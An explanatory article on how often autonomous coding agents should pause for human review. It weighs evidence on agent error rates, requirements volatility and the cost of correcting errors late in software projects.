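# How often autonomous coding agents should return to a human for review

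## What a review checkpoint is and what it must balance

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to write and change software. A developer gives it a task in ordinary language, and it repeatedly reads the existing code, edits it, runs commands and checks the results, with little or no human input. Use has spread quickly. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 31% of developers reported using AI agents, and a smaller follow-up from April 2026 in which 59% did.

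A run is the work an agent does between one contact with a person and the next, and it may last seconds or hours. At a review checkpoint, a person examines the agent's plan, a proposed action, or its code before work continues. Checkpoints take up developers' time and interrupt their concentration, but without them an agent that goes wrong early will keep building on the error until somebody notices.

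### One run, from request to submitted change

*Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent's basic mechanism in four steps. The software around the model, known as the harness, sends the model a description of the task. The harness then searches the model's reply for tool calls, which are requests in a fixed format for actions such as reading a file or running a command. If it finds one, it carries out the request, first asking the user for permission if the tool is sensitive. Finally, it adds the result to the conversation record and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until the model's reply indicates that the task is complete.

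Suppose a developer wants a like button on a website, an example from Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, a guide by the company that makes the agent Claude Code. With some invented detail, the run might go like this:

1. The developer types the instruction: add a like button to every post.
2. The agent searches the project, reads the files that display posts, and writes a plan. It will add a database table for likes, a function on the server that records them, and a button on the page.
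3. The agent edits the files. To create the table, it also has to run a command that alters the database.
4. The agent runs the project's tests, which are small programs that check whether the software behaves as expected. Two fail. It reads the error messages, corrects the code and runs the tests again until they pass.
5. The agent submits the change as a pull request, a proposed set of edits that the team can examine before merging it into the main copy of the code.

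A person could step in at nearly every stage. Before the run, the developer can write standing instructions and forbid certain commands. After step 2, they can accept or amend the plan. Claude Code has a mode for this, in which the agent explores and proposes changes without editing source files. During step 3, the harness can hold the database command until someone approves it. After step 5, someone can read the code before it reaches users.

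### Agreeing the plan, approving an action, reviewing the code

These are different jobs, and they protect against different things.

Developers agree on a plan with the agent before there is any code to read. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, most of them at one large technology company, and found that they put effort into plans largely to reduce the review and repair needed afterwards. But a plan never holds all of a developer's intent, according to one of the 19 developers whom Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, watched working with their usual agents. The developer explained that the agent fills some gaps by guessing, and that the guesses only show up at review.

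Action approval is permission for the agent to take one specific action. It matters because an action can do harm that doesn't show up in the code. For example, a badly chosen database command in step 3 could delete the site's existing posts without changing the like button's code.

Code review means checking finished work against what the developer wanted. It usually involves more than reading. One developer whom Park and colleagues observed first looked at how many tests passed, then clicked around the feature to see what broke.

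Developers who review an agent's code carefully do not seem to be much more careful when approving its actions. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Among the rest, the figure was 67%, but the difference was not statistically significant. These habits are self-reported, but they suggest that a rule requiring human review is incomplete unless it specifies which work the human must check.

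Developers can also watch an agent while it works. This isn't a checkpoint, because the agent doesn't wait for them. The evidence on how often developers do this is mixed. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% said they watched the output and intervened when needed. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely did so, perhaps because they handed over tasks small enough to check at the end.

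### Run length, stop conditions and escalation triggers

Setting a checkpoint schedule means choosing a run length, stop conditions, and escalation triggers. Run length is how long the agent may work before a person reviews what it has done. A stop condition is a rule, fixed in advance, that ends the run, such as when the agent has used up its budget or the same test has failed five times. An escalation trigger is an event or a doubt that makes the agent turn to a person before the run would otherwise end.

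In *Agentic Autonomy Levels* (2026), the engineer Addy Osmani recommends writing a contract before each run that includes a measurable stopping condition, a budget, and a statement of who gets involved in what circumstances. Tools don't require this. According to Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, the company's kit for building agents has no default limit on spending or on the number of turns (trips round the agent's cycle). A limit can also stop a run too early. In the documentation's example, an agent repairs some failing tests in three turns of tool use. A limit of two would have ended the run after the agent had read the files but before it had changed anything.

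The like button shows why none of these decisions can replace the others. Say the run length is thirty minutes. If the agent gets stuck on a failing test at minute eight, a stop condition saves the remaining twenty-two minutes. If it discovers at minute two that the site has visitors without accounts, and the request doesn't say whether they may like posts, an escalation trigger makes it ask before building on a guess. But a trigger that depends on doubt works only if the agent notices that it is unsure. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers. In the Claude Code sessions, the median turn (here, the agent's work on one prompt) lasted about 20 seconds, and the agent stopped to ask for clarification in roughly 3% of turns. Users interrupted it or pushed back on about half of their prompts. When the agent should have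 asked a question and didn't, the run length still limits how long it works before a human reviews the result.

Developers tend to want check-ins triggered by events more than by elapsed time. In a small survey for *Hedwig* (2026), a system that adjusts how much freedom an agent has, 11 of 21 experienced users preferred check-ins at key milestones, and another two wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened. In Wu and colleagues' larger sample, 65% wanted the agent to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to pause when instructions were ambiguous.

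### Three ways the work goes wrong

The goal may change while the agent is working. If the product team decides that it wants star ratings instead of the like button, the work on the button becomes useless even though the agent has done nothing wrong.

The agent may also misread the goal, for example by building a like counter that goes up with every click when the developer meant to allow one like per person.

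The agent may also interpret the goal correctly but make a mistake in the code. For example, each person is supposed to get one like, but a faulty database query records two when someone clicks twice quickly. On the screen this looks much like the misreading, but unlike the misreading, it can be fixed without a conversation first.

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 real sessions and identified 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to what the agent had done. The agent had misread the developer's intent in 27% of these episodes and produced faulty code in 18%. A typical misreading was a plausible guess at a vague request, such as building an endless scroll when the developer wanted numbered pages. In 44% of the misreadings, the developer had left a consequential gap in the request. In the largest category, at 38%, the agent broke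 a constraint the developer had stated explicitly, which is neither clearly a misreading nor clearly a plain mistake. The study counts only objections that developers typed, so it probably misses many small bugs they fixed without comment and may understate the share of plain mistakes.

Changed goals are harder to count. Baumann and colleagues classed the user as a "mind changer", someone who redirects the goal partway through, in 4.6% of sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the committed code and in 8.0% of the others. Those figures cover single sessions, but most goals last longer than one session. *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), a benchmark, separately labels a borderline case, in which the user never mentioned a requirement. For the agent, this is much like a changed goal, because the requirement isn't in anything it has seen.

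### What a test can catch and what needs a person

A test checks the software's behavior against an expectation someone wrote down, so it can catch a mistake if the expectation is right. For example, a test that clicks twice from one account and expects a count of one will expose the faulty query.

Tests may not catch a misreading when the agent writes them as well as the code. An agent that wrongly assumes every click should count will write a test that clicks twice and expects a count of two, and the test will pass. *TDD-Agent* (2026) had models generate tests and then refine their code against them. In most of the failures, the code passed the agent's own tests but failed the ones the researchers had held back. A test that the developer wrote beforehand could catch the misreading, but only if the developer thought of that case, which means a person has already done part of the reviewing.

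Existing tests can't detect that a goal has changed. The tests for the like button will still pass after the team decides to use stars instead, so someone who knows about the change has to tell the agent.

Even for ordinary mistakes, an agent's own tests are weak evidence. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents develop a feature over several stages, 73.8% of stages ended with the agent's own tests passing. Only 52.7% of those stages passed the hidden tests, compared with 50.4% of all stages, so a pass on the agent's own tests barely predicted a pass on the hidden ones. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) points to one reason. In 75.3% of failed runs, the agent had either skipped a relevant check of the path a real user would take or tested a substitute for that path. Human-written tests are better evidence, but they are not conclusive either. The evaluation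 organisation METR (2026) found that project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed a standard benchmark's tests. Those agents were from 2024 and 2025 and had no chance to respond to feedback, so the share may well be lower now.

*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents can now meet every stated goal of code review, faster and at a larger scale than people can. It still keeps a human role for high-stakes decisions and for changes whose correctness depends on requirements that no agent has had access to. The second exception covers goals that have changed or were never stated. The paper therefore differs from supporters of human review mainly on who should look for mistakes, and less on whether people should check the goals.

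### The trade-off

Frequent review takes time and effort. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 59% of developers rated understanding and reviewing code they hadn't written as very or extremely demanding, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with what agents produce. Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that each time they sent code back for a fix, they had to review it all again because the agent might have changed something elsewhere. Frequent review also interrupts the work. Morris (2026), in *Humans and Agents in Software Engineering Loops*, warns that people who insist on inspecting every line become the bottleneck.

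When reviews are less frequent, an agent can build more work on a mistake before anyone catches it. If the agent misunderstands the request for the like button at minute three and the developer reviews the work at minute ten, seven minutes of work are in doubt. If the developer reviews it after three hours, the agent may have built notifications, a page of popular posts and a weekly email on top of the incorrect like counter, and someone has to work out which parts depend on it.

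Agents seldom recover from their earlier mistakes. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave models chains of requests on the same code and found that, depending on the model, only 14–33% of the tests that failed along the way ever passed again. The repairs that did happen came within one or two requests. In *FeatureArc*, when the agent's own tests passed, the stage also passed the hidden tests 52.7% of the time overall, but only 24.5% of the time when the previous stage had failed. Some of that drop may reflect hard projects that go badly throughout, but it is consistent with errors accumulating.

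Most errors do little harm while somebody is around to catch them. Tang and colleagues judged that in 90.5% of their episodes the developer lost only effort and trust, and the system was not damaged. The log showed how a problem ended in only 9% of cases, but in those, 91% of the fixes came after the developer had pushed back. Supervision may be a large part of why errors did so little harm, so they may do more when developers supervise less. The interval between checkpoints should therefore depend on how often the agent makes errors, how fast the harm from them grows and how much effort a review takes, and it can be calculated from estimates of all three.

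### Why older project data matter

Software teams were recording how often requirements changed, and what late corrections cost, for decades before coding agents existed. The figures on changing goals are probably still relevant, because goals still come from people. Morris calls the human part the "why loop", in which people turn ideas into working software and revise them as they learn, and the building work the "how loop". Customers can still change their minds when an agent handles the how loop. The figures on cost are less certain to apply. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, notes that review used to keep pace because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior could write it, and agents have reversed that. Agents may also have made it much cheaper to discard work and start again. Gorman (2026), in *The Wall Confronting Reliable Coding Agent Autonomy*, already uses a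 curve of effort against defects, drawn long before agents by the software author Steve McConnell, to discuss how reliable agents can become. The curve may hold for agents, but it needs testing against data from agents before anyone uses it to set a review schedule.

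## How fast requirements change during a project

A requirement is a written statement of what the finished software must do or a limit it must stay within, such as "each person may like a post only once". Teams add, drop and rewrite requirements during a project. If requirements change often enough, an agent that works alone for an afternoon could finish a feature nobody wants any more.

Researchers measure the rate of change as requirements volatility. Nurmuliani, Zowghi and Fowell (2004), in *Analysis of Requirements Volatility during Software Development Life Cycle*, define it as a ratio over a given period:

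volatility = (requirements added + deleted + modified) ÷ total number of requirements

A team with 200 requirements that adds five, deletes one and rewrites two in March has a volatility of 4% for that month. A reworded sentence counts as much as a new payment system, so volatility measures how often requirements change but not how much work the changes cause.

### Rates across large projects

Capers Jones, whose consulting company measured clients' software projects, published rates of requirements change for more than a decade. In an article based on about 250 very large projects, Jones (2004) put new or changed requirements at 1 to 3% a month during analysis and design.

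Jones got these rates by measuring growth in function points, a unit of software size based on what a program does for its users (its inputs, outputs, stored files and so on). If a project has 10,000 function points when the team finishes writing the requirements and 12,000 when it completes the design ten months later, it has grown by 20%, or 2% a month. This method measures net growth, so it misses some of the changes that the volatility formula counts. If a team drops one feature and adds another of the same size, it has made two changes, but its net growth is zero.

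The projects were also unusual. Each had at least 10,000 function points, or roughly 1.25 million statements of C code. Only about 25 met their goals for schedule, cost and quality, while about 175 ran far over or never finished. Jones had examined some of the failures as an expert witness in lawsuits, and clients had commissioned the studies, so the sample may lean towards projects in trouble. It includes no agile projects, in which teams plan and deliver in short cycles, because teams seldom used those methods on software of that size.

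Jones's other publications give similar numbers. In a March 1996 column for managers, Jones reported an average of about 1% a month. At that rate, almost a third of a three-year project's features may be afterthoughts. He also described a project that ended with almost four times the functions first specified. Jones (2007), in *Estimating Software Costs*, gave a range of 1% to more than 3%, and Jones (2009), in *Software Requirements and the Ethics of Software Engineering*, gave a wider one, from under 1% to over 4%. These figures probably share much of their data, so they shouldn't count as separate confirmations. The tables in the 2009 article don't provide independent evidence either, because they are predictions from Jones's own estimating tool.

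Coding agents often work on software that people already use, where requirements seem to change more slowly. In the same article, Jones estimated that applications grow by 4 to 15% a year after release, or about 0.3 to 1.3% a month.

Lane and Boehm (2007), in *When Does Requirements Volatility Stop All Forward Progress?*, describe a simulation model by Susan Ferreira and colleagues that drew on survey data from 232 projects. More than 78% of respondents had experienced some requirements volatility, which had increased the size of the software by 32% on average. This is compatible with Jones's range, since a project growing at 2% a month would reach 32% after 16 months. But Lane and Boehm don't say how long the projects lasted, so readers can't convert the 32% into a monthly rate.

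### One release, month by month

An average rate of change doesn't show when the changes happen. Nurmuliani and colleagues followed one release of a large system that other developers use to build software, at a company they gave the pseudonym Global Development Systems. A typical release had about eight million lines of code, took 12 to 18 months and occupied around 120 full-time developers. The company used a waterfall process for this release, completing the requirements first, then the design, then the code and tests.

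Anyone on the development team who wanted a change that might affect the schedule had to file a change request. The project manager checked it and sent it to reviewers, and engineers made the change if the reviewers approved. Over 16 months the team filed 78 requests, about five a month. Forty-two of these concerned requirements. The researchers read each one, compared it with the project's documents and interviewed managers to find out what had changed and why.

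They then calculated volatility for each month from April to November 2002:

| Month | Volatility |
|---|---|
| April | 6.90% |
| May | 16.85% |
| June | 4.44% |
| July | 6.45% |
| August | 4.83% |
| September | 1.02% |
| October | 0.68% |
| November | 0% |

Volatility peaked in May, as the team finished reviewing its specifications and began the design. It rose again slightly in July, at the end of the design phase, and then fell to zero during testing. Nurmuliani and colleagues give an overall rate of 6% and call it tolerable. That seems to be a monthly average, since the seven months with changes average 5.9%. It is two to six times the rates Jones gives for large projects, although the two methods count different things.

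In *Investigating Requirements Volatility during Software Development Projects*, Nurmuliani (2007) describes these rates as applying to low-level requirements, the detailed statements beneath a broader goal. A team can rewrite many of those without reconsidering the product's purpose. However, changes too small to affect the schedule may never have been recorded on a form, so the true rate of small changes could be higher.

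### Where the changes came from

Five of the 42 requests combined several kinds of change. The other 37 were 21 additions, 8 deletions and 8 modifications. Nurmuliani and colleagues assigned each a reason, most often "design improvement" (12 requests), their label for changes that followed from the developers' better knowledge of the product or from points raised in reviews. They attributed six requests to functionality enhancement, such as a technical upgrade, and four to product strategy.

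From these they identified three main causes: changing market demands, developers' growing understanding of the product, and the company's own goals and policies. In one request, the team replaced a requirement to support a particular operating system with an alternative, because another company's software didn't support that system in that release. The problem had come up in a review of the functional specification, not through a change in what a customer wanted.

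That example suggests that dividing changes by their source is more useful for anyone supervising an agent. Some changes come from outside the work, as when a competitor launches a feature or a manager cuts the budget. Others come from examining the work and finding that a requirement is missing, wrong, unclear, redundant or in conflict with another. If design improvements are counted in the second group, it contains 21 of the 37 requests. The split is rough, because the forms contained little about reasons and the marketing group raised some requests in both groups. Still, examining the work seems to have caused at least as many changes as outside events did.

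### Expectations for late changes

The decline towards the end of the release fits what engineers expect. *Characterizing the Impact of Requirements Volatility on Systems Engineering Effort* (Peña and Valerdi, 2010) surveyed specialists from aerospace companies, universities and the US military. Most expected more than 20% volatility at the concept stage and less than 5% by the time the system went into operation. In a separate exercise, nine participants drew the volatility curve they expected, and the typical drawing had small peaks just after each change of phase. These are opinions from small groups, but the peaks resemble the one Nurmuliani and colleagues measured in May.

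NASA's *R015*, an entry on volatility in the agency's software engineering handbook, sets limits that tighten in the same way. Volatility of up to 40% is acceptable at the critical design review, where engineers check the detailed design, then up to 20% at the software integration review and 10% at the test readiness review. NASA lowers the limits because it expects late changes to do more damage to cost and schedule. These are limits for managers to apply, not measurements of actual projects, and they can't be converted into a monthly rate because NASA doesn't state a period for them.

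### Agile projects

Most of these figures describe large projects that tried to settle their requirements early. Agile teams expect to revise theirs. They divide the work into small items, choose a set for each sprint (a work period that usually lasts a few weeks), and plan again when it ends.

*Story points changes in agile iterative development* (Pasuksmit, Thongtanunam and Karunasekera, 2022) examined changes in story points, the units teams use to estimate relative effort, for 19,349 completed work items from seven open-source projects. An item counted as changed if someone altered its estimate more than an hour after the team had assigned it to a sprint. On average, 10% of items changed, ranging from 3% to 17% across the projects. The typical delay between assignment and change ranged from 1.8 to 16.9 days, depending on the project.

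A new estimate doesn't always mean a new requirement. In one case, a developer raised an item from 1 point to 10 because removing duplicate code was harder than expected, but the goal stayed the same. The researchers read samples of the changed items from four projects and found that 7% to 41%, depending on the project, also had a revised description of the scope. Changes to the goal itself were therefore probably much rarer than 10%. They also excluded three projects whose developers said they generally don't allow estimates to change, so the average across all agile projects may be lower still.

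In five of the seven projects, the person assigned to do the work made most of the changes. This suggests that many changes came from discoveries during the work, as with the duplicate code, rather than from new customer requests.

For *A Multi-dimensional Study of Requirements Changes in Agile Software Development Projects*, Madampe, Hoda and Grundy (2020) interviewed 10 practitioners and then surveyed 40, of whom 22 were in Sri Lanka. Slightly over half of the survey respondents said that requirements changes, defined broadly enough to include bug fixes, made up less than a quarter of their project's work items. Respondents could choose several reasons for change, and 32 chose functional enhancement, 28 design improvement, 27 missing requirements and 25 clarification.

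The study's introduction says that changes arise mostly in daily standups, the short meetings where a team reports its progress. But in the detailed answers, 64% of those who dealt with new functional requirements said that standups produced fewer of them than average. Planning meetings and end-of-cycle reviews ranked higher. Customers were the most frequent source of new functional requirements, but one tester said changes emerged when colleagues tried to write test cases, and a product owner said they most often arose when users worked alongside developers during coding. The rankings are weak evidence because the study had 40 respondents and vague answer options such as "average", but they fit the 2004 case study, in which changes clustered around occasions when people examined the plan or the product together.

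### The risk of refusing change

A team can reduce requirements volatility to zero by rejecting every change request. Davis, Nurmuliani and colleagues (2008) argue in *Requirements Change* that rejecting change is at least as risky as accepting it. They distinguish a need, which is what users want or lack, from a requirement, which is what the document says. Controlling the document doesn't give the team control over users' needs.

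Davis and colleagues argue that a project should minimize the cost of satisfying its customers' needs, rather than only the cost of building the documented system. The cost of building that system grows with the number and complexity of the requirements and of the changes to them, so minimizing it alone would mean having no requirements at all. The cost of satisfying needs also grows with the mismatch between the document and those needs. If needs shift and the document stays fixed, the team may deliver on time, within budget and with few bugs, and still fail its customers. Changing the document for no good reason adds cost without any benefit. Davis and colleagues conclude that requirements should change in proportion to needs.

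The argument for the mismatch is conceptual. It has no data behind it and its graphs have no scales, so a team can't use it to decide how much change is right. But it does show a limit of every rate above, because volatility measures only changes to documents. If a need has shifted and nobody has written it down, the recorded rate is too low, and an agent that follows the document perfectly will build the wrong thing.

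### From a monthly rate to one run

Suppose an agent's task depends on ten requirements, in a project where 2% of requirements change each month. A month has about 160 working hours, so an eight-hour run takes up one-twentieth of it. The expected number of changes to those ten requirements during the run is:

10 × 0.02 × 8/160 = 0.01

An expected number of changes this small almost equals the chance of at least one change, so that chance is about 1%. For larger values, the chance is 1 − e^(−x), where x is the expected number. At the 16.85% that Nurmuliani and colleagues recorded in May, x is 0.084 and the chance is about 8%.

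Here is the same calculation for other run lengths, again with ten requirements:

| Run length | 2% a month | 6% a month | 16.85% a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| 8 hours | 1.0% | 3.0% | 8.1% |
| 40 hours | 4.9% | 13.9% | 34.4% |

These numbers are approximate. The calculation treats Jones's growth in size as a count of changed requirements. It assumes that every requirement is equally likely to change, although agents may well get the tasks whose requirements are least settled. It also counts additions as changes to the ten requirements, when many additions would concern some other part of the product. This could make the estimate much too high, since additions made up 21 of the 37 simple requests in the 2004 case study.

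The formula also assumes that changes arrive independently and at a steady rate, but the evidence shows that they cluster around reviews. A run that overlaps with a specification review is therefore riskier than the monthly average implies, and a run on an ordinary day is safer. Finally, the formula counts only the hours when people are at work and might change something. There is almost no risk that a product manager will revise the goal during an eight-hour overnight run.

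The agile data give a rough cross-check. An agent often handles one work item at a time. If 10% of items change during a sprint of two to four weeks, and the changes are spread evenly, the chance that a given item changes during an eight-hour run is between 0.5% and 1%. The chance that its goal changes is probably lower, since many of the new estimates reflected only the item's difficulty.

### Is it worth stopping a run to check for changes?

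Suppose a developer interrupts the eight-hour run halfway through, only to check whether the requirements have changed. At 2% a month, there is a 0.5% chance that one of the ten has changed by then. If it has, the interruption saves at most the remaining four hours of agent work. The check therefore saves little more than a minute of the agent's time on average, or about ten minutes in the peak month, and the developer has to break off from something else to do it.

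For ordinary tasks, the chance that someone outside the run will change a requirement is a poor reason to stop a run that lasts a few hours. The team can get most of the same protection with less effort if whoever changes a requirement also stops the agents working on it.

The conclusion is less secure for big tasks, for runs that last days, and for new products whose makers are still working out what they want. For example, even if requirements change at a rate of 2% a month, a big task that depends on a hundred of them has about a 10% chance that at least one will change during an eight-hour run. If the team is about to review the specification, it makes sense to hold the review before starting the agent.

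A large error in the data could also change the answer. If the true rate were five times Jones's 2%, the halfway check would still save only about six minutes of agent work on average.

### Changes that wait for someone to look

The calculation works less well for changes that come from discovery. A missing requirement has been absent from the start, and the team finds out when someone examines the design, tries the feature or runs into a contradiction while coding. The chance of finding one depends more on how much work there is to examine and who examines it than on how many hours have passed.

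This matters more with agents because they change who discovers the problem. In the projects that Pasuksmit and colleagues studied, the developer doing the work was often the one who saw that an item was bigger than it had looked. When an agent does the work, the team won't learn of the problem until the next review unless the agent notices and reports it.

Agents may also raise the monthly rate of change. Some requirements change because of outside events, which don't depend on how fast the team works, so a customer has less time to change their mind when an agent finishes a task in an hour instead of a day. Others change because of what the team discovers while working, and those changes come faster when the work does. Suppose that discovery accounts for half of a 2% monthly rate, and that agents let a team work ten times as fast. Changes from outside events would stay at 1% a month, but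 changes from discovery would rise to 10%, for a total of 11%. Both assumptions are invented for illustration, and no study described here measured such a team. But the example shows why a rate from 2004 may still hold for changes from outside events and be badly out of date for changes from discovery.

Baumann and colleagues found "mind changers" in 4.6% to 8.0% of real agent sessions, far more than the 0.1% that the calculation gives for an hour's work at 2% a month. The measures differ, and a developer at a keyboard changes course more freely than a company changes a formal specification, but outside events alone are unlikely to explain so large a gap. More likely, people revised what they wanted once they saw what the agent was producing.

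Reviewing requirements can also cause them to change. Davis and colleagues list four reasons why requirements change after everyone has agreed to them. In three of them, people want something new after reading the document, playing with a prototype or using the current version. The fourth is a change in the situation where people use the system. The peak in May 2002 may reflect faults already in the specification that the reviews exposed, new wishes that the reviews prompted, or both. The timing alone doesn't show which.

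A team that reviews its agents' work more often should expect to record more requirement changes, even if its customers' needs change no faster than before. Some of those changes will bring the product closer to what people need, and finding them early is a good reason to schedule a review as soon as there is something worth looking at. Others will be passing preferences that take up agent time and require another review. The reviewer can ask which need a change serves before sending the agent back to work.

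## What it costs to correct an error late

When a review reveals a wrong requirement, somebody has to correct whatever the agent has already built on it. Software engineers have long believed that errors take much more effort to correct the longer they stay in a system. Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) call this the delayed issue effect in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* If the effect is large, agents should stop for review often, even when the reviews are a nuisance. Long runs are much less risky if an error takes about as much work to fix after a day as after ten minutes.

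### Where the claim comes from

Barry Boehm, a software engineer, reported in 1976 that errors cost more to fix the later they are corrected, and he made the finding famous in his 1981 textbook, *Software Engineering Economics*. A chart in the book combines data from large systems at IBM, GTE, Bell Labs and the aerospace contractor TRW. It shows the cost of a fix rising about a hundredfold on large projects before the developers deliver the software. The cost rises less on small projects.

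The usual explanation is that later work comes to depend on the mistake. McConnell (2001) pointed out in *An Ounce of Prevention* that changing one sentence of a specification can mean changing hundreds of lines of code, dozens of tests and many pages of user documentation. The highest published ratio McConnell had seen was for requirements errors that reached users, which could cost 50 to 200 times as much to correct as errors that developers caught soon after making them.

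*Bossavit's Leprechauns book* (Ladkin, 2018), a review of programmer Laurent Bossavit's sceptical book on software folklore, gives a reason to expect this kind of multiplication. One change in the requirements causes several in the design, each of those causes several in the code, and each of those causes several in the tests. If each change caused three at the next step, one corrected requirement would lead to 27 changes in the tests. Ladkin concedes that nobody can put real numbers on the steps. He says Boehm's own estimate was 4.6.

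Not every mistake spreads like this. Of the two faults in the like button, the faulty query that records two likes after a quick double click sits in one place, and a developer can repair it next week about as easily as today. The misread rule, under which every click counts, is harder to correct once the agent has built notifications and a page of popular posts on top of the counter. Delay does little harm by itself, but dependent work tends to pile up in the meantime.

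Boehm later softened the claim. In *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List* (2001), Boehm and Basili write that fixing a problem after delivery is "often" 100 times more expensive than fixing it during requirements and design, and explain that they added "often" deliberately. For small, noncritical systems, they put the ratio nearer to 5. They say a good architecture can reduce it considerably even in large critical systems, by keeping most fixes inside one small module. They also estimate that about 80% of avoidable rework comes from 20% of the defects. If so, the average cost of an error is a poor guide to the cost of the few that cause most of that rework.

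### The figures for spacecraft

Some of the most dramatic numbers come from a NASA study. Stecklein, Dabney and colleagues (2004), in *Error Cost Escalation Through the Project Life Cycle*, estimated how the cost of fixing a requirements error grows with the phase in which engineers discover it:

| Phase of discovery | Relative cost of the fix |
|---|---|
| Requirements | 1 |
| Design | 3–8 |
| Manufacturing or build | 7–16 |
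| Integration and test | 21–78 |
| Operations | 29 to more than 1,500 |

These figures apply to a system that combines hardware and software, on the scale of a large spacecraft, a military aircraft or a small communications satellite. Correcting an error in such a system can require rebuilding a part, and engineers may not be able to reach that part after launch. A developer who asks an agent to change a website has neither problem.

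The ranges are also estimates from three costing methods, one of which used a hypothetical project. Menzies and colleagues looked up the nine earlier results that the NASA paper cites as studies of error costs. Only Boehm's book used real project data. Four of the others were fictitious examples, and one was a pen-and-paper exercise. The earlier results therefore add almost no support to NASA's own estimates, though their weakness doesn't discredit those estimates.

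### Bossavit's criticism and the replies

In a research note titled *Rubric*, Bossavit found similar problems with a set of ratios popularised by the textbook author Roger Pressman. According to these ratios, an error that costs 1 unit to correct during design costs 6.5 just before testing, 15 during testing and 60 to 100 after release. People often attribute them to a study by the "IBM Systems Sciences Institute". Bossavit found that the institute was a training programme for IBM's employees, not a research body, and that Pressman had cited course notes from 1981. Any project data behind the ratios would date from that year or earlier.

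In another case, authors had cited a 1999 presentation by Robert Grady of Hewlett-Packard for a chart it didn't contain. As Bossavit's *Diseased disciplines* explains, the familiar chart plots the cost of requirements errors against the phase in which they were discovered. Grady's chart plotted the cost of errors discovered after release against the phase in which developers had made them, so it can't show how the cost of correcting the same error changes with delay. In a 1989 article apparently about the same research, Grady had also acknowledged that the research lacked accurate records of the time engineers spent on fixes and used averages from other studies instead.

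Bossavit argues that Boehm's curve rests on few studies and that Boehm misrepresented them. TechWell's *What Does It Really Cost to Fix a Software Defect?* (2013) reports that one of those studies had a 2:1 ratio in the opposite direction.

Defenders of the claim replied that a lack of proof doesn't make it false. Morgan (2018) made this point on the same mailing list as Ladkin, and noted that properly controlled trials in software engineering are difficult and expensive. Ladkin agreed with Bossavit that nobody had proved the effect, but thought that a rough number was still better for planning than none, and that the true multiplier was unlikely to be as low as 1 or as high as 100,000.

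That is a fair reason to believe in some increase, but it doesn't help much with choosing a run length. A fivefold increase and a hundredfold increase would justify very different schedules, and the older reports cover that whole range. Menzies and colleagues mention workshop participants from Toshiba and IBM who said that fixes after delivery cost 137 and 117 times as much as early fixes on large projects. They also mention data from NASA's Johnson Space Center in which certain noncritical errors took 1.2 hours to fix early in a project and 1.5 hours late. The raw data behind most of these numbers are no longer available.

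### What 171 projects showed

Menzies and colleagues therefore tested the effect on newer records. They analyzed 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014, mostly in the United States and Mexico, in fields such as banking, aviation, medical devices and consumer applications. The typical project was small, with about six people working for two months to add or change some 4,200 lines of code.

All the teams used the Team Software Process, a method of planning and record-keeping from the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. Developers logged when they started and stopped each task and subtracted interruptions. They also logged each defect and the phases in which it was introduced and removed. A defect was anything they had to change in a finished piece of work to make it correct, so even a typing error counted if a reviewer found it. Around a quarter of the fixes only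 changed documentation, such as comments and messages.

The researchers then calculated the time per defect:

time to fix a defect = time spent on the task that removed it ÷ number of defects found in that task

If three people each spend 30 minutes in a review and find six defects, the review has taken 90 minutes of work, or 15 minutes per defect. This measure includes the time spent looking for errors, repairing them and checking the repairs.

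Here are the times, in minutes, to fix errors in the requirements and in the code. Only the slowest tenth of fixes took longer than the 90th percentile.

| Where the team removed the error | Requirements error: median | Requirements error: 90th percentile | Coding error: median | Coding error: 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements review | 13 | 42 | – | – |
| Design inspection | 9 | 38 | – | – |
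| Code inspection | 13 | 45 | 10 | 32 |
| Unit test (single parts) | 10 | 40 | 12 | 45 |
| Integration test (parts together) | 33 | 95 | 14 | 58 |
| System test (the whole) | 24 | 126 | 13 | 47 |
| Acceptance test (with users) | – | – | 16 | 60 |

Requirements errors took no longer to fix at unit test than at the first review, but about two and a half times as long at integration test and almost twice as long at system test. The threshold for the slowest tenth of fixes rose by more, from 42 minutes to 126. Fix times for coding errors hardly changed.

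None of this resembles the old curves. Menzies and colleagues call an effect steep if the cost at each phase exceeds the costs at all earlier phases combined, so the running total more than doubles with every phase. If requirements, design, code and the first three kinds of test count as six phases, a 13-minute fix would have to grow to at least about three and a half hours by system test to meet that definition, but the median was 24 minutes.

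The researchers also checked whether the smaller increases could be due to chance. They counted a difference only if it passed a statistical test at 99% confidence and was large enough that a random fix from one group would take longer than a random fix from the other at least 60% of the time. Only one comparison met both criteria. Errors from the planning phase took a median of 24 minutes to fix at unit test, against 8 minutes at requirements review.

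The result surprised people who had taught the opposite. Wilson (2021), in a review also titled *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, wrote that he had shown students Boehm's curve for over twenty years, and that all four undergraduate textbooks he still owned included the exponential increase.

### How far the result reaches

The study is good evidence against a steep, universal rise in fix time, but weaker evidence that delay has no effect. Fix times varied widely. For requirements errors removed at system test, the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles was 108 minutes, more than four times the median. Some comparisons may also have involved as few as 30 errors. With so much variation and so few errors, a statistical test can easily miss a real doubling in fix time.

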